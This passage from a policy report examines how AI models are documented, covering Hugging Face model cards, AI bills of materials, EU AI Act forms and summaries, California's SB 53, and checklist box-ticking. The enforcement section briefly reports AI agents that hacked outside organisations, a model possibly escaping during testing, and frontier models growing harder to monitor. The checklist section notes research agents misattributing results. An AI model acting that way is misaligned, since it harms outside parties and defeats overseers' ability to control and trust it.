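| Basic details of the model | 85 |
| Intended use | 69 |
| Training data | 39 |
| Limitations | 38 |
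| Evaluation and performance | 36 |
| Bias | 23 |
| Misuse | 15 |
| Risks | 13 |
| Safety | 13 |
| Privacy | 8 |

Even the figure of 69 is generous, because many developers wrote more about how to run the model than about what it was for. Cards in Nvidia's repository generally covered privacy, safety and risks, while most of Kaggle's had little beyond basic details and use. A company-wide template might explain Nvidia's results, but ten cards are too few to be sure.

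The percentages depend heavily on the sample and on what counts as covering a subject. Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of their 100 Hugging Face cards, a far higher rate than in either of the other studies. The ranking of subjects varies less, and developers usually document technical facts more often than harms. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared cards with 26 sets of guidelines on ethics and AI and found a similar pattern. Developers emphasised capabilities and reliability, and neglected explainability, user autonomy and fairness.

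### Copied risk sections

Rao and colleagues found a risk section in 64,116 cards, but 96 per cent of these had exactly the same risk text as another card. Removing the duplicates left 2,672 cards, or about one distinct risk section for every 170 cards on the site. Some of the duplicates may be unedited templates. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) also discarded identical passages, along with irrelevant documents, and analysed the remaining 265 documents.

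Copying is sometimes reasonable. Many uploads are compressed or lightly adapted versions of a well-known model. A compressed copy of Meta's Llama probably has most of the original's biases, so Meta's warnings may be more accurate than anything the person who compressed it would write. But someone who retrains a general chatbot to answer medical questions creates risks that the original developer had no reason to describe. The count of duplicates includes both cases, so it shows how little original risk text there is but can't show how much of the copied text is wrong.

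*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces how documentation changes as models pass from one developer to the next, using family trees built from the base model entries of 1.86 million models. Further down the trees, model cards tended to be shorter, and developers used templates and automatically generated text more often.

The licence entries also changed, usually from restrictive to more permissive terms, and sometimes conflicted with the original model's licence. A card can therefore contain a valid licence entry that is legally wrong. Because the card also names the base model, software could compare the two licences and flag the conflict, much as it could check some REACH waivers against numbers elsewhere in the dossier.

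### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to find which products contain that component. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security group OWASP, as widely adopted standards for these lists. Neither originally covered important parts of an AI system, such as its training data, but both now have fields for AI. A list that uses those fields is an AI bill of materials.

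Few developers seem to publish these records. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have not yet reached large-scale adoption. The reasons include low awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping records current, according to *AIBoMGen* (2026). Having two partly incompatible standards also makes adoption harder.

For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) therefore made the records themselves by running OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator collects what information it can from each repository and puts it in CycloneDX format. The middle column of this table is inferred from the nature of each field.

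| Field | Where an entry can come from | Records with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | The repository | 100% |
| Type of tokenizer (the part that splits text into pieces) | A configuration file | 62% |
| Licence | The developer picks one | 73% |
| Datasets | The developer lists them | 39% |
| Energy consumption | A meter or estimate during training | 19 records |
| Technical limitations | The developer writes them | 17% |
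| Safety risk assessment | The developer writes it | 10% |
| Intended use | The developer writes it | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | The developer writes them | 0% |

Every record had all the strictly required fields filled in, but these hold only things like the format's name and a serial number. The generator gives 20 of its 100 completeness points for them. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, so a record can get nearly half the points with almost no information about the model's risks.

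The description field shows that a field can be filled in without being useful. It had an entry in 99.99 per cent of the records, but only 211 records (0.2 per cent) had more than a placeholder.

The zeros are less informative. Mehraj and colleagues found intended use in 69 of their 90 cards, so it can't be absent from all of the nearly 98,000 reasonably popular models. The generator probably failed to recognise it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may affect which fields appear, and this could also have lowered the figures for limitations and safety. However, the 17 per cent for limitations matches what Liang and colleagues found with a different method in 2022.

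Part of the problem is that the generator runs after the developer has finished, when some facts are no longer available. *AIBoMGen*, by Erfan and colleagues, describes a tool that records the datasets and software environment during training and signs the record. *AIGen*, by Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), describes a tool that also connects to the software developers use to manage training, and combines fixed rules with language models to fill in the SPDX fields. These methods should make the technical entries more complete. A signature helps show that nobody has altered the record, but not that its claims are true.

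### Drafting risk sections with a language model

If writing about risk is the obstacle, a language model could produce the first draft. Rao and colleagues, most of them at Nokia Bell Labs, built RiskRAG to do this. It starts from a description of the model and works in five steps:

1. It searches the 2,672 distinct risk sections for those of the most similar models, and a public database of 649 AI incidents for cases involving similar systems.
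2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrites what it finds as short statements, such as "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions", and sorts them by type of harm.
3. A second tool suggests realistic uses for the model, and the system matches each risk to the uses it affects.
4. The system collects ways to reduce the risks from the same cards and matches them to the risks.
5. It ranks a risk higher if it affects more uses or has already caused harm in a recorded incident.

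This method relies on similar models having similar risks, which is often a reasonable assumption. For example, two language models trained on the same web pages will probably share some stereotypes. The method works less well for risks that no developer has written down and no incident has exposed. If developers published the drafts without editing them, later drafts would draw on earlier ones, and the number of cards that mention a risk would be a poor measure of how many people had considered it.

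#### What the evaluations tested

Rao and colleagues compared the system's output with the risks that developers had listed in 215 popular cards. Given ten similar cards to draw on, the version they chose found 75 per cent of the listed risks, but only 20 per cent of its suggestions matched a listed risk. The unmatched suggestions may still have been valid, because the developers' lists were probably incomplete. The team read the output for the ten most downloaded models and judged most of the suggestions relevant. For a text model from Google, the system added hallucination and misinformation, which the card had left out. Other suggestions were repetitive or belonged to a different model, and the comparison did not include the later step that should remove them.

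This measures agreement with what developers wrote. Nobody tested the models to find out whether they had the risks.

In the first user study, 50 AI developers considered using a chatbot to screen job applicants and wrote to their manager asking for approval. Each used a RiskRAG report for one model and the risk sections of an ordinary card for another. Of the developers, 74 per cent preferred the RiskRAG report. The group rated it one point higher on a five-point scale for the range of risks it covered and for clear advice on reducing them. Ratings for ease of understanding and relevance to the task did not differ significantly.

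The second study had 115 participants: 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They chose between two models for a media task, such as writing subtitles, then read about the models' risks and could change their minds. After reading the RiskRAG reports, developers and designers explained their choices significantly better, mentioning more risks. The improvement was not significant for media professionals. Between 58 and 70 per cent of each group preferred the RiskRAG reports.

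The scoring somewhat favoured RiskRAG, because the score depended partly on how many risks participants mentioned, and those who had read about more risks had more to mention. Three of the researchers who built the system also did the scoring. RiskRAG's reports differed from the ordinary cards in both layout and content, so either could explain the result. The team deliberately paired models with no clear right answer, so the study can't show that anyone chose a better model. Participants became less confident after reading about the risks, but the drop was not significantly larger with RiskRAG.

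Both studies tested people who read the reports, so it remains unclear whether developers given a draft about their own model would correct it, delete the embarrassing parts or publish it unread. The high rate of copying suggests that many would publish it unread.

### Why so little is written about harm

In the records that Erfan and colleagues generated, 73 per cent had a licence and 10 per cent had a safety risk assessment. Developers don't always fill in what software uses and skip what only people read, though these two figures fit that pattern. The site uses the task entry for filtering and for its try-out box, yet Bajcsy and Keyrouz found that 1.52 million of the 2.3 million models had no task entry. Many of those are probably personal experiments that hardly anyone downloads, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 73 per cent. Most of the popular cards also covered intended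 use, which the site's filters don't use.

Effort explains more of the pattern. A developer can choose a licence in seconds, but has to test a model, or at least think hard about it, to describe its limitations. Liang and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study in which limitations and uses were the hardest sections to write. When a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, they took an average of 40 minutes each. Sections that needed no effort did appear. In 2022, two automatic training tools had written about 85 per cent of the sections on environmental impact.

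Developers' answers fit this explanation. Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. Among the publishers who answered the question, 64 per cent said that time pressure always or often kept them from documenting a model completely, and 38 per cent said the same of technical complexity. The figure was 28 per cent each for lack of a clear standard and lack of demand, and only 13 per cent for competitive concerns. But the survey can't rule out deliberate omission, because people may be reluctant to admit leaving out something embarrassing and only about 7 per cent of the publishers invited took part.

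Some developers also document more than others. In the generated records, 49 per cent of models with both a linked research paper and a list of datasets had an entry for limitations, compared with 7 per cent of models with neither. This may be partly because researchers who have written a paper have usually had to discuss limitations already.

Better documentation probably doesn't reward developers enough to change this. After Hugging Face added the cards, downloads of the 42 models rose moderately relative to similar models without new cards. Bajcsy and Keyrouz found only a weak link between downloads and how closely a card's vocabulary matched the NIST templates, and no link among the most popular models. In the survey, users wanted a mandatory card template, while publishers were more interested in standard names and version numbers. Users who found a card inadequate often looked elsewhere,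 tested the model themselves or switched to another one, so the developer might never learn that the card was the problem.

These explanations are hard to separate because nearly all the entries that software uses are short facts, and nearly all the entries about harm are prose. The "not-for-all-audiences" tag is an exception. It concerns harm, but it takes seconds to add and changes what visitors see. Researchers could check how many models in a sample that produce explicit images have the tag. If most did, effort would be the more likely obstacle, but if few did, it would suggest that developers avoid advertising harm even when disclosing it takes almost no time.

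## EU forms for general-purpose AI models

In the EU, companies have to document some of what developers on Hugging Face supply by choice. Article 53 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, meaning one that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these companies, which the Act calls providers, must:

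- document the model for the authorities
- give information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content they used to train the model

Providers of open-source models are mostly exempt from the documentation duties, but they still have to publish the summary. Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which might escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. The Act calls such large-scale dangers systemic risks.

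Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, released in July 2025, to turn these duties into specific steps. A company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents this as less work than proving compliance another way.

### The Model Documentation Form

The Code's transparency chapter comes with a Word file, the *Model Documentation Form*, that covers roughly seven subjects.

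| Subject | Main items | How the company answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company, model name, release dates, any earlier model it is based on | Short text and dates |
| Design | Architecture, kinds of input and output, size | Tick-boxes, numbers, and text of 20 to 100 words |
| Distribution | How customers get the model, licence | Lists, links and short descriptions |
| Use | Intended or forbidden uses, suitable products, hardware and software needed | A link to the usage policy, and text of 100 to 300 words |
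| Training process | Main steps, and reasons for the main choices | Text of 400 and 200 words |
| Data | Types, sources, amount, selection, filtering | Tick-boxes, numbers, and text of 200 to 400 words |
| Computing and energy | Training time, number of operations, megawatt-hours | Numbers, with a description of how the company measured them |

The word counts are only recommendations. Many of the tick-box lists have an "other" option, and the file does not check whether answers are plausible.

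Crosses in three columns show whether an item is for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), national authorities or downstream providers. A model's provider sometimes has to enter the same fact at different levels of precision for different readers. These are the entries for an invented language model.

| Item | AI Office | National authority | Downstream provider |
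|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) | 40 billion | 15–50 billion | 15–50 billion |
| Training data | 12 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens | Not included |
| Training time | 80 days | 1–3 months | Not included |
| Operations used in training | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Not included |
| Reasons for the main training choices | About 200 words | The same | Not included |
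| Hardware needed to run the model | Not included | Not included | About 100 words |

This is sensible because one form rarely suits every reader. A company building a customer service chatbot needs to know what hardware to buy, but not the number of operations.

The AI Office could also use the exact figures to check the entries against each other, although this is an inference and the Code doesn't ask for it. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Six times 40 billion times 12 trillion is about 2.9 × 10²⁴, which matches the entry. If the company had entered 2.9 × 10²³, at least one of the three numbers would probably be wrong. The check needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters at a time, and a company that invented all three numbers could easily make them agree. National authorities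 have rounded figures, so they could run only a rough version, and downstream providers couldn't run it at all.

#### Who sees a completed form

Downstream providers should receive their documentation items without having to ask. The AI Office gets its items only on request, and national authorities must go through it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. The *Transparency Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also requires signatories to answer downstream providers' further questions within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

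Signatories have to record all the information listed in the form, but they may use their own layout. The AI Office might therefore receive the same kinds of information from two companies in different layouts, which would make it harder for software to compare them.

Everyone who receives the information in the forms must keep it confidential. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of it but doesn't require them to. Outside researchers therefore can't audit the completed forms as they have audited drug labels and trial results, and can't tell whether companies have filled them in or whether the entries are accurate.

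The form also has no entry for test results, dangerous capabilities or past incidents. The entries closest to safety cover intended uses and how the company looked for illegal or biased training data.

### The public summary of training data

The training summary is the one document that Article 53 requires every provider to publish. Its separate template requires general information about the model, a list of data sources, and an account of how the provider respected copyright and removed illegal content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires different amounts of disclosure depending on where the data came from.

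| Source | What the company discloses |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Very little, since the rightsholders already know |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the company collected | The crawlers it used, the period, the kinds of content, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content |
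| Its own users | Minimal information about data from its products |
| Text or images made by AI | Names of the models that made them, if those are on the market |

Smaller companies can list the top 5 per cent of domains or the top 1,000. Companies do not have to state what proportion of their data came from each source, and they report the total amount of text or images by picking one of three very broad ranges. The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, and under the Act's preamble the summary should be simple and in narrative form. The campaign group Open Future had proposed precise figures for size and composition, and complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission watered this down.

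A photographer might want to know whether a company trained an image model on her website. If the site is small, its domain probably won't be in the top 10 per cent, so even a complete and accurate summary wouldn't show whether the company used it. The Commission recommends that companies answer such questions on request, but they don't have to. The AI Office also won't check whether a company used a particular photograph.

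#### Who has published one

The large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began. Their paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, reports four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They also found a similar but unlabelled document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any.

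By December 2, 2026, the count had risen to 80 summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, whose public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, uses the same team's method. The lab had graded 64 of them and had found no summary for 46 models that it thinks need one. This table, compiled from the lab's lists, covers some of the largest developers and the Swiss AI Initiative, a public project.

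| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with none found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |

Only ten of the 64 summaries got an A or B for both transparency and usefulness, and all ten came from smaller companies or public and open-source projects. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab found none for GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab may have missed one, because the law only requires companies to publish the summary alongside the model and there is no central register.

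Some providers published their summaries months after releasing the model. Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card that described its training data in general terms, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* cited this as an example of a large provider failing to meet even the template's reduced standard. The tracker now lists a summary for that model. The prospect of fines from August 2026 may have encouraged companies to publish the missing summaries.

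#### What the grades measure

Evaluators grade a summary by answering 242 questions, such as whether the company gave its name and whether it gave a contact address. Each answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and important questions count for more. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score combines accessibility and comprehension.

The scores for Phi-4 show how a document can follow a form and still disclose little. Its document scored 87 per cent for the transparency of the document as a whole, which covers things like layout and availability, but only 4 per cent for its account of public data sources. The entry on whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data reads "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

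The grades partly reflect the standards of Blankvoort and colleagues, who counted optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that disclosed more. For the first five summaries, one evaluator checked the other's scores instead of scoring separately. A company can also do well because it has little to disclose. Bria's summary got an A for usefulness, but Bria says it trained only on licensed data, about which the template has few questions.

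Correctness is the hardest part of a summary to judge from outside. An evaluator can spot contradictions between sections or broken links but can't normally see the training data, so a summary that omits a large collection of pirated books could still get a good grade.

Blankvoort and colleagues also found that the narrative format made summaries difficult to compare. Companies answered the same question in different ways, and even the layouts varied. The team would have preferred a template that restricted answers to expected forms. This would have made their work easier and would probably have reduced irrelevant answers like Microsoft's, but it wouldn't have revealed the missing books.

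#### Missing reasons

A second index found the same weakness. Orr (2026) reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that training data, especially how companies acquire it, remained among the most opaque aspects of AI systems in Stanford's December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. He thinks copyright lawsuits have given companies a reason to disclose little. This could also explain why open-source projects get better grades than companies with more to lose in court.

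Orr doubts that longer lists of data would solve the problem. A list doesn't show why a company chose some sources over others, or how its crawler decided which pages to visit. Research on web crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked sites in English. He also warns that documentation tends to turn improvised decisions into a tidy story after the event.

In the Model Documentation Form, a company explains how and why it made its main training choices, in a recommended length of only 200 words. Only the AI Office and national authorities can obtain this explanation, so the public sees the list of sources but not the reasons.

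### The safety report

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It asks companies to carry out a process and then explain the result, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks of its model and describes a scenario for each.
2. It analyses them by testing the model, modelling how harm could occur and estimating the risk. It also keeps monitoring the model after release.
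3. It compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether to go ahead.
4. Before releasing the model in the EU, it sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on its assessment and its safeguards.

The company must keep the report up to date. A small company can give less detail, and a company can cover several models in one report if their assessments depend on each other. The Code specifies what belongs in the report but provides no form with tick-boxes or numerical ranges.

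The EU therefore puts much of a model's identity and inputs in fields, and leaves the case for releasing it in prose. This is reasonable, because two companies can count parameters the same way but may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that companies make several such choices, including what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. They don't have to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This might let readers compare companies' decisions even if the arguments stayed in prose.

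The full reports go to the AI Office, and companies publish summaries only "as necessary". An outsider who reads a summary can judge whether the argument makes sense, but can't check it against the full report or the test results. For the most serious risks, the public therefore has to rely on the company and the AI Office to establish whether the report is accurate.

### California's SB 53

California relies more on publication. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish basic facts, risk summaries and a safety framework, in any format they like. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The statute also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that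 risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The ban on false statements gives companies a reason to be accurate, which a completeness check doesn't, but proving a violation may still require evidence from inside the company.

### Enforcement by late 2026

In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law. Whether a company has signed is a poor predictor of whether it publishes training summaries. The AI Accountability Lab graded three summaries from Meta but found none for four models from IBM, which has signed.

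Article 53 has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. Providers of models already on the market when Article 53 began to apply have until August 2027 to publish a summary. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, but enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

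The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model and test it, and require a company to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

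The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had contacted developers that had published no training summary or had ignored its informal questions. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. A company that doesn't reply can get a second request and then a fine.

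The first cases about safety concern incidents rather than incomplete forms. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. If it doesn't, a company could complete every document for its released models while an unreleased model posed the greater danger.

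According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The same newsletter describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office already has the legal power to test models and has opened a confidential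 channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report that a company's entries are false.

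## How forms encourage box-ticking and what reduces it

Completed copies of the EU's Model Documentation Form are confidential, but older forms give some idea of how carefully companies are likely to answer. Box-ticking means meeting the formal test of a requirement without serving its purpose. It isn't necessarily dishonest, and a form can encourage it in at least five ways.

### How a complete form ends up uninformative

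Checking that a field has an entry takes much less work than checking that the entry is true, so regulators tend to test for presence, as ECHA originally did with chemical dossiers. Comparing two documents can still miss false claims. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers written by AI research agents, which sometimes take a real number from their results and attribute it to the wrong thing. A checker that only looks for the number in the results will pass these papers.

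A form also needs an answer for questions that don't apply, and vendors of hospital software could mark several performance figures as unavailable. Using one answer for different situations causes a problem. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to attach a checklist to their papers. In the template, which *Pix2Fact* (2026) reproduces, "N/A" can mean either "not applicable" or "not available". Authors who ran no experiments can therefore give the same answer as authors who never recorded the computing resources their experiments used. The template also asks for a sentence or two of justification, which would distinguish the two cases if authors wrote it carefully.

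Most developers who included a risk section on Hugging Face seem to have copied from an earlier form. Copying saves time, but it lets people answer without thinking about the product they are describing.

Fear of blame can have the opposite effect and make a form too full, as it probably did with the longest drug labels.

Finally, a list of hazards can draw effort away from hazards that aren't on it. Many suppliers of combustible powders gave no explosion warning when OSHA's list of physical hazards left out dust. This is the least certain of the five mechanisms, because the suppliers might have overlooked dust even without a list.

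### Theories of symbolic compliance

Sociologists have long studied this kind of behaviour, which researchers call symbolic compliance. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because these make them look legitimate, and then keep the procedures separate from their daily work. Lauren Edelman later studied how US employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but was vague about what employers had to do. Many set up equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures, and judges increasingly accepted these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

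Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made a related argument about auditing in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). As audits spread through British public life, auditors often examined an organisation's own control systems instead of the quality of its work. Organisations responded by producing things that auditors could check, so an audit could reassure people without revealing much.

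These theories predict that documented and actual practice will differ most when the goal is vague, the real result is hard to observe and the checker looks only at documents. They also predict that requiring a new document without adding a new check will change little beyond the paperwork. Both predictions seem relevant to AI safety, though that is an inference. The theories are less helpful for estimating how large the gap will be or identifying which kinds of check would prevent it.

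### A randomised trial of a required checklist

The ARRIVE guidelines list what scientists should report about experiments on live animals, such as whether they allocated the animals to groups at random. Many journals endorse the guidelines, but papers often leave out much of the recommended information. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether requiring a checklist would improve compliance.

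Researchers randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE between March and June 2015 into two groups. For 845 of them, the journal told authors that they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, listing the page where each item appeared, before the manuscript could advance. If authors ignored the request, staff asked once more and then let the manuscript continue. The other 844 manuscripts went through the usual process. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

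Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 332 from the checklist group and 340 from the other. Two trained assessors scored each paper on the 38 items in the guidelines without knowing which group it came from, and a third settled their disagreements.

| What the paper reported | Usual process | Checklist required |
|---|---|---|
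| All 38 items | 0% | 0% |
| Living conditions of the animals, such as food, light and temperature | 52% | 74% |
| Whether the researchers allocated animals at random | 29% | 42% |
| Calculation of the number of animals needed | 4% | 8% |
| Whether the people measuring results knew which animals had the treatment | 19% | 19% |

The median paper covered 39.5 per cent of the relevant items with the checklist and 36.8 per cent without it. The only statistically significant improvement was in the reporting of living conditions. The difference for random allocation also looks large, but Hair and colleagues had not planned to analyse it separately and did not test its significance.

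The checklist group did at least slightly better on 29 of the 38 items, which suggests that the checklist had a small general benefit. But the team had designed the trial to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30 to 50 per cent on one item, and thought that smaller ones would not justify the extra work for authors. Manuscripts in the checklist group also spent a median of nine days in the editorial office, compared with six in the other group.

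Reporting of living conditions may have improved most because authors can easily add those details to a finished manuscript, whereas they can't change the experiment afterwards. That can't be the whole explanation, since details of housing should be just as easy to add, and fewer than 3 per cent of papers in either group gave them.

The trial is strong evidence about a checklist whose answers nobody checks, but weaker evidence about checklists in general. Hair and colleagues cite studies of ten Nature journals that required authors to complete a different checklist when they first revised a paper. Reporting improved significantly compared with similar papers in other journals. The journals were not a random sample, so something else about them could have contributed, but the result is a good reason not to dismiss checklists.

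### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and several of the largest make authors complete a checklist. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to questions such as whether they have shared their code.

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the conference's own report on NeurIPS 2019, gives the most direct estimate of how often a "yes" was unsupported. About 40 per cent of authors said they had provided code with their submission. At least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5 per cent of those papers, but no reviewer did for the other 28.5 per cent.

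Some of those answers were probably honest. A busy reviewer can miss a link, and *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) found comments from authors at other conferences who had answered "yes" because they planned to release their code later. The figure also covers only one question, which is easy to check. The NeurIPS report listed the accuracy of answers to each question as an open problem. Most later research has also measured what authors report, not whether anyone can reproduce their results, according to *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026).

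Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 checklists from four conferences on natural language processing (software that handles human language) in 2020 and 2021. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but papers with "yes" to everything were accepted less often than this trend predicted, probably because some authors ticked every box without reading the questions and reviewers judged the paper instead of the checklist. Authors seemed to report eight of ten items more often than in 50 papers from 2018 that researchers had checked by hand. But the later figures are the authors' own claims, so the comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit.

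The conferences kept these answers private, and Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing them so that authors would be more accountable. EMNLP, one of the largest conferences in the field, did so in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected all 73,922 answers from 3,214 accepted papers. The results are not encouraging, at least in the main track, which had 1,809 of the papers:

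- When authors had to explain a "no", 44.9 per cent of the explanations had ten words or fewer, including 213 that were blank.
- In 15.5 per cent of checklists, the authors contradicted themselves, for example by answering that they had not created or used any data or software and then that they had documented it.
- In 53 per cent, the authors did not claim to have discussed the potential risks of their work.

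A short explanation can be adequate, so the first figure somewhat overstates the problem. The last figure is also hard to interpret, because some research has no obvious risks. Jinnath and Zhao mention only 223 "no" answers to the risk question, so most of the other authors apparently chose "not applicable", which needs no explanation on this checklist. They did not measure how often a "yes" was true, but they noticed that some authors cited a section as discussing risks when it covered only technical limitations.

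*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 per cent, but much of the improvement came before the conferences introduced checklists. The study tracked seven kinds of information at each conference. Of the 35 resulting trends, only 15, about as many as chance would produce, rose faster after the conference introduced its checklist or, in one case, an optional statement.

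Descriptions of hardware were the exception. The share of NeurIPS papers that included one had been rising by less than one percentage point a year, and then rose by almost twelve points. Authors know what hardware they used and can describe it in a sentence, as they can with animals' living conditions.

This before-and-after comparison could miss some real effects. Open datasets were already so common that their use could not have kept rising at the old rate, and one conference had only two years of data after its checklist. Coakley and colleagues also counted a paper as sharing code if it mentioned a link, without testing whether the link worked. They found such links in 69 per cent of the experimental papers from 2024. *Position* (2026) looked for the code itself and found it publicly available for only around half of that year's papers at three of the conferences. It also cites another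 study that found 20 per cent. The samples and methods differ, so the gap doesn't measure the rate of false claims.

### Forms or weak checks

Forms may not be to blame for box-ticking, since free-form reports also contain boilerplate and weak checking could spoil either format. NeurIPS has tried both formats on the same subject. In 2020 it required authors to write a section on how their work might affect society. The brief official guidance included a ready-made sentence for theoretical work, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Only later did the organisers replace the separate section with a checklist question about negative impacts, as *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) recounts.

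Expert scrutiny did affect decisions on some papers that year. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns, and the organisers sent 13 flagged papers to ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the section or removed problematic data. But the conference had received more than 6,700 submissions the year before, so 13 papers is very few, and the advisers may have objected more to the research than to how the authors described it.

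The clinical trial registry was more complete than journal articles. This is also evidence against blaming forms for box-ticking, although staff checks may explain part of the difference.

Weak checking probably explains most of the false and empty entries, but the design of a form can mislead people even when every entry is true. Doctors could misread the pregnancy risk letters even when the letters were correct, and better checking would not have prevented that.

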